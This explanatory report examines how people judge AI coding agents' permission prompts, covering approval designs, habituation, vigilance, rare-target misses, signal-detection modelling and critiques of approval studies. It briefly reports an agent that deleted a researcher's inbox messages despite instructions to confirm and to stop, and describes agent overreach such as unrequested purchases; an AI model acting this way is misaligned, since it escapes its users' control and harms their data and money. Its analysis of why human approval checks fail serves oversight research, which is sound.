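# How people judge AI agents' requests for approval: comprehension, fatigue and error rates

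## What a person is asked when an AI agent seeks approval

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. Many agents stop before some of these actions and ask a person to allow or deny them. This request is called a permission prompt. Researchers have begun to measure how well people judge these prompts, mostly by showing them harmful or unwanted requests and counting how many they approve. The counts vary widely, and much of the variation comes from differences in what the researchers asked people to judge.

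Permission prompts are common in commercial agents. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production systems as of April 2026, including the coding agents Claude Code (from Anthropic) and Codex (from OpenAI). All 21 relied on their users for part of their security. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users set boundaries, such as the folders or websites an agent may reach, and 14 let users write policies for the agent. Claude Code and Codex did all three. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, also found that four of the five commercial agents they tried asked for approval during their work.

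Wang and colleagues worked from manuals, engineering blogs and other public documents, so they may have missed internal checks. Their count is also out of date. In April 2026 they had found no production system that used an automated reviewer, a model that decides in place of the user, to check actions against the user's intent. In August Anthropic made such a reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

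### One request from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent has edited a file, and the next step is to run the project's tests. The model cannot run anything itself, so it writes a proposed call to a tool, which is an operation that the surrounding software makes available. Here the tool is the command line, and the proposed command is `npm test`.

The software checks this proposal before any person sees it. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, custom scripts run first and can block the proposal, and the user's rules then apply even if a script has allowed it. A rule that denies overrides one that asks the user, which overrides one that allows. Most commands that only read, such as listing the files in a folder, run without a prompt. If these checks neither allow nor block the proposal, and the user has not handed decisions to the automated reviewer,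 the request goes to the user.

*SemaClaw* (2026) describes the design of a personal agent. When a tool call needs approval, the program running the agent pauses and sends the user the tool's name, the proposed details and a rationale.

What the user sees is short. In the example that Anthropic gives in its documentation for Claude Code, the prompt consists of a heading, the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test` and a line stating that the command requires approval. The user can choose among four answers:

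- yes;
- yes, and stop asking about commands that begin with `npm test`;
- yes, and switch to the automated reviewer;
- no.

If the user approves a command, it runs and the model receives the result. If the user refuses, the agent ends its turn, unless the user has typed a reason, in which case it continues and takes the reason into account. Users can also attach a comment to an approval, but Claude Code delivers it after the action has run, so a user can't make approval conditional by writing "yes, but only if the database is off". The design in *SemaClaw* lets the user change a request before approving it. Wang and colleagues found that option in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, but the most common arrangement in production let users approve or refuse a request and have the software remember their answer.

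The agent waits for approval because the software around the model makes it wait. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who had explicitly told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Yan concludes that an instruction to the model is not necessarily an enforced boundary.

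OpenAI separates two settings in Codex. The sandbox, a confined area of the computer, determines what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask. The common policies OpenAI lists are to ask before any command outside a trusted set, to ask only when the agent needs to leave the sandbox, and never to ask. Two people using the same agent for the same job may therefore see very different numbers of prompts.

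### One action, a whole plan, or a rule

A plain yes to `npm test` is an action-bound approval. It covers only that one action, with the details specified, so running the tests again requires another yes.

Some systems ask for approval of a whole plan instead. Devin, a coding agent that Wang and colleagues examined, presents a plan at the start and the finished code changes at the end. This reduces interruptions, and a plan is easier to follow than a string of commands. But a plan is also less detailed, so someone who approves "update the login page and test it" does not see each command the agent will run.

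A standing rule goes further and settles in advance whether all actions of a given kind are allowed, blocked or sent to the user. The scientific platform in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) combines such rules with prompts. By default, its coding agents may edit files in the user's project folders and read logs and documentation without asking. They must ask before submitting a scientific workflow to run, and before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because a file there could change the agent's own permissions.

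A developer can turn an action-bound approval into a standing rule with one keystroke. If they choose "don't ask again" for `npm test`, Claude Code saves a rule that applies to later sessions anywhere in that code repository. The rule also covers `npm test` followed by any other text. Permission to edit files, by contrast, lapses when the session ends. Wang and colleagues found that standing permissions mostly accumulate, since users can often narrow them in principle but rarely do. A person who chooses "don't ask again" to get through a busy afternoon may well not realize that they are also deciding what the agent can run next month.

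### What the approver has to know

To answer a prompt well, a person needs to know what will run, what it will affect, whether the task calls for it and whether anyone can undo it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). The practitioners said their decisions similarly depended on the action's scope and risk, its fit with the task, the environment and their familiarity with the agent. OpenAI says the automated reviewer in Codex considers a comparable set of factors, which are the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact.

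Most prompts describe what will run and leave the reader to work out the rest. Wang and colleagues found products whose prompts gave almost no context for the action. Claude Code shows the raw command, which helps people who can read commands. Prompts for file edits and plans have better displays, such as a side-by-side view of a file before and after an edit. The everyday prompt to approve a single command shows the least information.

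An action's effects often depend on facts that appear nowhere in its text. Deleting every temporary file in a project folder may be safe or ruinous, and only someone who knows the project can tell which. Uploading code to a shared repository is routine unless the repository is public, in which case it leaks the code.

The text of a command also doesn't always show whether anyone can undo it. The command `git reset --hard` returns a project's tracked files to their last committed state. If nobody has changed those files since, nothing is lost, but if somebody has a day of uncommitted work in them, the same command erases it. Anthropic now gives its automated reviewer the state of the repository before commands like this one.

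Whether the task calls for the action depends on what the user meant. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended it to do. For example, an agent may have valid permission to read a mailbox when its task doesn't call for reading it.

Even a truthful display can leave the effect unknown. The words `npm test` name a script, and the project's own files determine what the script does. Say that in March it runs 200 checks and prints the results. In April a colleague adds a line that also clears out old test reports, to save disk space. The next time the agent proposes `npm test`, the prompt looks exactly as it did before, and every word of it is true. An approver who has seen it 50 times recognizes the name and does not know that the old reports are about to disappear. To find out, they would have to open the project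 file before answering, and few people do that for a command they recognize. *(This is an invented case, and a harmless one.)*

A standing rule has the same gap. Claude Code matches its rules against the text of a command, so a rule saved in March still lets a script run without a prompt in April, even if the script has changed. Anthropic directs users to the sandbox for limits that should hold however a command is worded.

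### Three kinds of test request

Experiments on approval usually place a bad request among ordinary ones and record what the person does. A bad request can be openly dangerous, outside the task or misleading, and studies often fail to distinguish between these types.

A request is openly dangerous when the harm is visible in its text. In an Anthropic study with paid testers, a prompt partway through a coding session displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester answered. Since anyone who read and understood the command could refuse it, an approval suggests that the tester did not read it or could not follow it.

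A request can also accurately describe an action that goes beyond the task the user gave. Such an action is called overreach. Yan had people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass and looking at recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The prompts stated the data, recipient or amount in plain language. To recognize overreach, the approver has to remember the task and compare the action with it, so reading the prompt carefully is not enough. Some approvals may not be mistakes in the ordinary sense, since a traveller might be glad of the lounge. Yan allows for this by assessing what the task authorized separately from what participants had said they preferred.

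A deceptive request has the normal format, but its wording or appearance leads the approver to misjudge what the action will do. Yan notes that under a common standard for connecting agents to tools, no central authority verifies that a tool's name and description fully match its effects, so a display can misdescribe an action. In a test with deceptive requests, a person may read every word, remember the task and still approve, so the error count is evidence about the display at least as much as about the reader.

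An error rate for one kind of request therefore does not reliably predict the error rate for another. Someone who skims may approve both the dangerous command and the lounge pass, while someone who reads closely will stop the command but may still be fooled by a false description. A reviewer could do well in all three kinds of experiment and still approve the altered test script, because nobody described it falsely, the task called for it and its text looks innocent.

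### Counting the errors

This report distinguishes four measures. Prevalence is the share of requests that are harmful. The miss rate is the share of harmful or unauthorized requests that the reviewer approves, and the false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the reviewer denies. The approval rate is the share of all requests that the reviewer approves.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests, 10 are harmful, a prevalence of 1%. A perfect reviewer denies those 10 and approves the other 990. A careless reviewer approves 8 of the harmful requests and denies 20 of the safe ones, for a total of 978 approvals.

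| Reviewer | Harmful requests approved | Safe requests refused | Miss rate | False refusal rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Careless | 8 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 80% | 2.0% | 97.8% |
| Approves everything | 10 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The careless reviewer lets through most of the harm and still has the lowest approval rate of the three. Anyone who judged care by that figure would pick the wrong person. The reason is plain from the formula. Write $p$ for prevalence, $m$ for the miss rate and $f$ for the false refusal rate. The approval rate is then

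$$A = p\,m + (1 - p)(1 - f).$$

When $p$ is 0.01, the term $p\,m$ is at most 0.01, so the approval rate differs by only one percentage point between a reviewer who catches every harmful request and one who catches none. A few needless refusals are enough to hide that difference. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. If harmful requests are rare, this rate is equally consistent with careful and careless reviewers.

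The miss rate should be reported with the false refusal rate, because a person who denies every request has a miss rate of zero but gets no work done. Yan reports a similar pair of measures for each permission design, the share of overreach it blocked and the share of required actions that went ahead.

The prevalence of overreach also differs greatly between experiments and daily use. In Yan's simulated day, seven of the 18 actions (39%) were overreach. A reviewer just as careless as the one in the table, with the same miss rate and false refusal rate, would approve about 91% of requests there instead of 97.8%.

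Standing rules also change the share of harmful requests among those a person sees. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common sequence in which deny rules block dangerous actions, allow rules pass low-risk ones and a person reviews the rest. If allow rules approved 900 of the 990 safe requests in the invented set, the reviewer would see 100 prompts, 10 of them harmful, and a perfect reviewer's approval rate would fall from 99% to 90%. Two products with different rules can therefore have different approval rates even if their users are equally skilled.

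## Why attention to repeated requests falls: theory and laboratory findings

In one experiment with coding agents, people caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts. At least five things could explain such a decline. People may stop responding to a familiar display, lose concentration over a long session, miss harmful requests because they are rare, trust the agent too much, or reasonably decide that checking isn't worth their time. These explanations call for different remedies. Most of the evidence comes from people who watched dials, searched pictures or sorted email, so it is only indirect evidence about permission prompts.

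### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response caused by repeating the stimulus. Thompson and Spencer (1966), who studied leg reflexes in cats, listed its main features. The response fades faster when the stimulus is frequent and mild. It recovers after a pause, and a strong new stimulus can bring it back. Responses to similar stimuli also weaken.

If people habituate to approval prompts in this way, they will pay less attention to the 50th prompt than to the first, whatever it contains. A serious request that looks like the routine ones will get the same reduced attention. The obvious remedies are to show fewer prompts and to make the serious ones look different. Varying every prompt would probably help less, since people can get used to variety too. Researchers have also observed habituation to security warnings in field tests.

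Habituation explains why people stop looking at requests, but not why someone who reads a whole request still misjudges it. So a more striking prompt is unlikely to help someone who can't read shell commands.

### Time on task

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for occasional signals over a long period. In Mackworth's *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), participants spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in one-second steps, and had to report its rare double steps. They missed about 16% of these in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and the rate changed little after that.

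In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer studied the same problem in computer defence. Participants performed worse when signals were rarer and when events came faster, and they reported a high mental workload.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in vigilance experiments, such as Mackworth's dial, look for brief signals, whereas people who screen medical images can look for as long as they like. Like those images, a permission prompt stays on the screen until someone responds, so a moment's inattention won't make them miss it. But they may answer it while thinking about something else. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute the misses of rare targets mainly to wandering attention.

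If vigilance is the problem, misses should rise with time spent reviewing, even when the prompts look different, and fall after a break. This explanation best fits someone who supervises several agents all afternoon. A developer who answers five prompts an hour between other jobs isn't really doing a vigilance task. The remedies are shorter sessions, a slower pace and, in a team, taking turns.

### Mental fatigue and "decision fatigue"

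Approval fatigue, the loss of care that comes with many requests, could result from either mental fatigue or habituation. Mental fatigue is a state of the person after prolonged effort, whereas habituation is tied to a particular stimulus. A mentally fatigued reviewer should do worse even on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, and changing the layout won't relieve the fatigue. A habituated reviewer may skim familiar prompts even when well rested.

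People often describe the problem as "decision fatigue", the idea that each decision uses up some of the capacity for making the next one well. The idea draws on ego depletion, the theory that self-control uses up a limited resource. Baumeister and colleagues (1998) reported that people who had eaten radishes while resisting chocolates gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles. A 2010 meta-analysis by Hagger and colleagues estimated the average effect in such studies at 0.62 standard deviations, which is substantial for psychology.

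The ego depletion effect was close to zero in a large preregistered test that Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) coordinated across 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. Some participants first did a letter-spotting task that required them to hold back a response, while others did an easier version. Everyone then did a second task that demanded self-control. The groups differed by 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15). Baumeister and Vohs objected that the letter task was a poor way to deplete self-control. Vohs and colleagues (2021) ran another test with different procedures in 36 laboratories, with 3,531 participants, and found an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

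The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory is also disputed. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole judges and found that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero within each session, then recovered after a food break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) replied that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without a lawyer, who usually lose, tended to come last before a break.

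These results undermine the claim that each approval uses up part of a limited supply of willpower, and with it the idea that a product could safely allow a fixed number of decisions a day, such as 40. Ego depletion is therefore a weak reason to ask people for fewer approvals, though there are other good reasons. The laboratory tasks were short, so the results don't show that people can review prompts for six hours without getting tired.

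### Rare targets

People miss rare things more often than common ones, even when they know what to look for. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), observers looked for a tool in pictures of overlapping objects, somewhat like baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did.

One explanation is that people stop searching too early after seeing many pictures without a tool. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected instead that observers often saw the tool but had already pressed the key for "absent". They had 20 young adults search 1,400 displays each and let half of them press another key to reverse their previous answer.

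| Share of displays with a tool | Miss rate, no correction | Miss rate, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

With the correction key, the effect of prevalence was no longer statistically significant. Some effect may have remained, because each group had only ten people and the miss rate still rose from 4% to 10%. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) later found that with more complex, baggage-like pictures, observers still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

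For an agent, the equivalent of the correction key is a short delay before an approved action runs, with a button to cancel it. This should help a person who approves a deletion by reflex and notices a second later, but not someone who never realized that the action went beyond the task. An undo button also can't help once a message has been sent.

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that their result applied to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, while the students took less than three seconds. They also cited a radiology experiment that found no significant effect of prevalence. But Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found one in a working hospital. Over nine months they slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into ordinary breast screening, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers.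 When six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in one session, they missed 12%. The cancers were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the gap, but part of it may come from the study setting, where a false alarm doesn't send a healthy patient for more tests. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, also found that trained observers miss rare targets, which together with the hospital result shows that training and slow, serious work don't remove the problem.

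Email is closer to permission prompts because the reader has to judge text. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave participants 300 emails in a simulated office job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. According to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019), the sample was 33 students. Each participant in the 1% condition received only three attacks, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

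Sawyer and Hancock concluded that the more attacks a filter removes, the rarer attacks become in the inbox and the worse people do on the ones that remain. The same could happen with agents. Rules that block dangerous actions, or an automated reviewer that catches most of them, make harmful actions rarer among the prompts that still reach the user. A filter can still reduce total harm even if the user gets worse at catching what it misses, but it would be a mistake to multiply the filter's miss rate by a human miss rate measured without the filter.

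The rarity of each particular kind of harm may matter too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The items also differed in appearance, so frequency may not explain the whole gap. Still, someone who often refuses unwanted purchases may miss a rare request to publish a private file.

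Attempts to stop people missing rare targets have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempts, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also produced more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports more success with known targets scattered through the task, again with feedback. The benefit depended on how often the matching target appeared in these probe trials, and it seemed to carry over poorly to other targets. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each case.

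Practice at refusing dangerous commands may not help agent users notice an unwanted purchase, so test requests would have to cover the kinds of harm that matter. Incentives may also help a little. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets, but how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than its reward.

### Reliance on automation that usually works

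A user whose agent has worked well for weeks has a reason to stop checking it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed research on complacency, which is insufficient monitoring of an automated system, and automation bias, which is using a system's advice in place of one's own search for information. The review found both in experts as well as novices. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for the person's attention, and simple practice did not remove it.

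Having other tasks can make people worse at monitoring automation, as an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) shows. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand and managed its fuel while an automated system watched the engines. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose automation had varying reliability. When monitoring the engines was the only task, people did it well whether the reliability was constant or varied.

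For approvals, this predicts that misses depend on the agent's record and on what else the person is doing. Someone who has heard that an agent is excellent might approve its first request without checking it, before any habituation could occur. A visible mistake should make people more careful, at least for a while. To reduce misses, a product can hold requests until the user has finished another task, or show evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as a list of the files that will change. A rationale written by the agent may make automation bias worse, because the approver can accept the explanation without looking at the action.

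### When ignoring prompts is reasonable

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that users who ignore security advice are often making a sensible economic choice, whereas the explanations so far treat inattention as a failure. Following advice takes everyone some effort every day but benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims. Suppose an attack affects 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. Avoiding it is worth at most 0.98 seconds per user per day, so any daily precaution that takes longer wastes more time than the attack does.

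Herley found no evidence that browser warnings about a website's certificate, the file browsers use to check the site's identity, had ever saved a user from harm. He concluded that practically all of these warnings were false alarms. Most came from legitimate sites with expired or mismatched certificates.

The same reasoning gives a simple test for permission prompts. Let $t$ be the time needed to check a prompt, $p$ the prevalence of harmful requests, $r$ the share of harmful requests that checking would stop, and $H$ the harm from one of them, measured in time. Checking is worthwhile on average if

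$$t < p\,r\,H.$$

If a check takes 10 seconds, one request in 1,000 is harmful and checking stops half of those, the harm must exceed 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. By this test a developer whose worst risk is an hour of repairs is right to click through. A developer whose agent can delete a customer database is not. *(The figures are invented.)*

Herley's argument is a calculation from estimated losses, and it has weak points. He observes that attackers went without certificates rather than risk triggering a warning. If so, the lack of true alarms is partly evidence that the warnings worked. His argument also relies on banks covering most fraud losses, whereas the person who approves an agent's action may lose their own work or expose someone else's data. Approvers weighing only their own interests leave out the harm to that other person, so a choice that is reasonable for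 them can be bad overall.

False alarms cause similar trouble for professionals. Software that watches networks for intruders often has false alarm rates above 95%, according to *Cry Wolf* (2020). *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites earlier research finding that operators tend either to obey all alarms or to ignore all of them if they can't tell from the available information whether an alarm is real. An approver who sees only a cryptic command similarly lacks the information to judge whether it is safe.

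If people ignore prompts for this reason, they should be more attentive when the stakes are visibly high or a check is quick. Removing needless prompts will make each check more worth the effort, as will information that cuts a check from ten seconds to two, but telling people to be careful won't.

### How the same reviewer can miss 25% or 90%

In signal detection theory, a person's ability to tell harmful requests from safe ones is separate from how suspicious they must be before they refuse. This threshold for refusing can change a great deal while the ability stays the same.

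Suppose a number $x$ represents how dangerous a request seems to the reviewer. It averages 0 for safe requests and 2 for harmful ones, and each group is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is called $d'$, so here $d' = 2$. This reviewer would pick out the harmful request about 92% of the time when shown it beside a safe one.

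The reviewer refuses any request whose $x$ is above some cutoff $c$. To find the best cutoff, start with how much more likely an impression $x$ is to come from a harmful request than from a safe one. Dividing one normal curve by the other gives $e^{2x-2}$. Now let a miss cost $K$ times as much as a false refusal. Refusing has the lower expected cost when

$$e^{2x-2} > \frac{1-p}{pK}.$$

Taking logarithms gives the cutoff:

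$$c = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-p}{pK}.$$

The miss rate is the area under the harmful curve below $c$, or $\Phi(c-2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The false refusal rate is the area under the safe curve above $c$, or $1-\Phi(c)$.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, relative to a false refusal | Cutoff | Miss rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 1 | 1.33 | 25% | 9% |
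| 1% | 1 | 3.30 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 100 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |

At 34% prevalence there are about two safe requests for every harmful one, so moderate suspicion is enough to justify a refusal. At 1% there are 99 safe requests for every harmful one, and the reviewer needs much stronger evidence to refuse, even though they can tell the requests apart as well as before. The cutoff rises above 2, the score of a typical harmful request, so the reviewer approves most harmful requests. In 1,000 requests this reviewer makes about 9.5 errors, against 10 for someone who approves everything, so careful review has little benefit if both kinds of error are equally bad.

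Counting a miss as 100 times as bad as refusing a safe request almost exactly cancels the 99 to 1 odds that a request is safe, and the cutoff returns to the midpoint between the two averages. The reviewer now stops about 8 of the 10 harmful requests in 1,000 but also refuses about 158 safe ones, so only one refusal in 20 stops a harmful request.

These numbers are illustrative. The value $d' = 2$ doesn't come from data on people reviewing agents, and real reviewers don't know the prevalence or calculate the best cutoff. Evidence is mixed on the assumption that ability stays constant as prevalence changes. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that low prevalence typically reduces both correct detections and false alarms, as a higher cutoff would. In Fleck and Mitroff's group without the correction key, the average error rates imply a $d'$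 of about 3.7 at all three levels of prevalence, although those estimates are based on only a few false alarms. However, an experiment in *So Many Phish, So Little Time* suggests that low prevalence can also reduce people's ability to recognize phishing emails, in which case the miss rate would rise more than the change in cutoff predicts.

The example also shows how two kinds of remedy differ. Warning people about the harm a miss can cause moves the cutoff, so they miss fewer harmful requests but refuse more safe ones. Making harmful requests easier to recognize can reduce both errors. If better information raised $d'$ from 2 to 3, the reviewer in the last row would miss about 7% of harmful requests and refuse about 7% of safe ones, instead of 16% of each.

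## Experiments in which coding agents ask to run dangerous commands

Two studies published in August 2026 measured how often people approve dangerous commands from a coding agent. In an experiment by Anthropic, paid testers approved 86% of them. In a public browser game that imitates an agent's permission prompts, players approved about a third. The first study appeared in a product announcement and the second on a developer's blog. Both leave out details that a scientific paper would normally give.

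### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 people through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded the participant's answer.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, so the miss rate was 86.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate is about 12% to 16%, so chance is a minor concern and any serious doubts have to be about the study's design.

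Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automated reviewer in Claude Code, which it calls auto mode. The reviewer blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers had approved 800 of those and refused the other 137. The reviewer allowed only six commands that testers had refused.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
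| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A system that ran a command only when both a person and the automated reviewer had approved it would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands, or 89.6%. That is six more than the automated reviewer would have stopped alone, a gain of a little over half a percentage point, and the person would have to answer every prompt.

The gain is small partly because testers refused few commands, and partly because their refusals overlapped with the automated reviewer's. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but only 5.2% (six of 116) of those it let through. If the two had made their mistakes independently, testers would have refused about 16 of those 116. A difference that large would arise by chance in about one in 200 studies, if each session counts as a separate observation. Some commands were probably harder for both to catch,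 so multiplying the two miss rates would underestimate how many dangerous commands get past both.

The table describes a person who answers every prompt. Someone who saw only the few actions an automated reviewer was unsure about could spend longer on each, but Anthropic did not test this.

Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. The automated reviewer's 89% score comes from a broad test if there were 1,053 different commands, but if there were only nine, each shown to about 117 testers, the reviewer could have scored 89% by always catching eight and always missing the ninth. The overlap in the table could then come from that one command.

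The commands may also have been unusually easy to catch. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command probably had little to do with what the agent was doing. When an agent causes harm on its own, the harmful command often looks like a step in the task. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode, used tasks that made the user's aim clear but deliberately left unclear what the agent was allowed to touch. It found a much higher miss rate than the 17% Anthropic had reported for real use, mainly because the automated reviewer did not check file edits.

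### The missing false refusal rate

Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, but Anthropic does not report how often they refused ordinary ones. Without that second figure, nobody can work out how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones. In the model from the previous section, $d'$ measures this ability, and each possible false refusal rate implies a different $d'$.

| Share of safe commands refused (assumed) | Implied $d'$ |
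|---|---|
| 13.6% | 0 |
| 3% | 0.8 |
| 0.1% | 2.0 |

In the first row, testers cannot tell the two kinds of command apart and refuse one prompt in seven at random. They need prompts they can understand. The 3% in the second row is the share of permission prompts that Claude Code users refuse in daily use. In the third row, testers can tell the commands apart as well as the reviewer in the previous section's examples, but they refuse only when a command looks extremely suspicious. Since they can already recognize many dangerous commands, a good reason to refuse might help them more than clearer prompts.

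The automated reviewer's 89% also comes without the share of legitimate actions it blocked. According to *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Anthropic had earlier reported that auto mode blocked 0.4% of legitimate actions in real use. If that rate also held in the study's sessions, the automated reviewer's $d'$ would be about 3.9, far above anything in the table. So knowing the missing rate probably wouldn't reverse the comparison between people and software, although the 0.4% comes from a different set of actions.

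A reviewer that refuses often can still miss the dangerous command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests automated approvers for coding agents. One approver, TS-Guard, blocked at least one command in 86.8% of the tasks in one set. But in the dangerous tasks it blocked the command that caused the harm only 8.8% of the time, the same rate at which it wrongly blocked the harmless counterparts.

### Did the testers get worse?

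Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's block rate stayed flat. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people do worse as sessions get longer, which fits the laboratory findings on repetition.

But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study compared testers who saw it early with different testers who saw it late. Only testers whose sessions reached 50 prompts could be in the late group, and people who approve quickly may well reach that point more often.

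That kind of selection could produce the whole decline without any fatigue. Suppose careful testers refuse 25% of dangerous commands, hurried testers refuse 5%, and neither rate changes during a session. The early group would refuse the published 17% if 60% of its testers were careful, and the late group would refuse the published 5% if only hurried testers got as far as 50 prompts.

Placing the command at a random position would solve part of the problem, if all sessions were long enough. Anthropic does not report how it chose the position or how many testers were in the late group. If that group had 100 testers, the 5% would be five people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

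The automated reviewer's performance stayed steady, which helps rule out the possibility that the late commands were harder to recognize. Together with the laboratory evidence, this makes a real decline fairly likely, but its size is unclear.

Even if the decline in refusals during a session is entirely real, it explains little of the low overall refusal rate. About 83% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session approved it. If every tester had refused as often as that group, the overall refusal rate would have been 17% instead of 13.6%. Whatever led most testers to approve was therefore present before they had answered many prompts in the study. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, trusted the agent, been unable to understand the command, or not cared what happened to the test environment.

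### What the testers had to lose

The testers could reasonably have been indifferent to the danger, because they were not working on their own code or on any real project, and a command that wiped the machine would have done them little harm. Herley's argument applies here, because even a two-second check isn't worth the time when the harm to the approver is close to zero. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied said that how closely they check an agent depends on the consequences of the action, the importance of the task, trust and time pressure. Developers with a week of their own unsaved work on the machine might refuse far more often than these testers did.

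On the other hand, the testers may have been more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. But if they thought they were being evaluated on finishing the coding task, they would have had a reason to keep approving requests.

It is also unclear how much the testers knew about programming. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the chart caption that Willison (2026) quotes. Someone who can't read shell commands may approve a dangerous one after looking at it carefully, while an experienced developer who approves it has more likely not read it.

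Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures in the announcement that made auto mode the default, and had already argued in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that repeated prompts lead to approval fatigue. The counts may still be correct, but the announcement links to no fuller report, so outsiders cannot see the commands, the instructions to testers or the results at each point in a session.

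Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, accepts that automated review is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also asks for independent confirmation of the announcement's separate claim about resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. In a note added to his results, the game's author treats the experiment as confirmation that asking about everything causes fatigue, but the comparison of early and late testers is too weak to confirm that by itself.

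Despite its headline, Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice makes sense only if people who know the stakes and are paying attention do much better than 13.6%. The experiment did not test such people. Its commands were openly dangerous, so it also did not measure how people respond to deceptive requests.

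### A game with 409,000 decisions

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses more than 40,000 plays of a browser game, in which players made 409,000 decisions to approve or deny commands. Each player supervises an imaginary coding agent for 60 seconds. The game tested people who were paying attention, since players know that some of the commands are threats, and when they make a mistake they lose points and the game freezes for a couple of seconds.

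A typical play had about ten decisions, or roughly one every six seconds. About 34% of the commands were threats, so most players saw three or four. On average, they missed 33.7% of the threats.

That average includes the 7% of plays in which the player approved everything. Without those plays, the average catch rate rises to about 71%. Of all players, 35.2% caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. The other 14.4% did so partly by blocking more than that.

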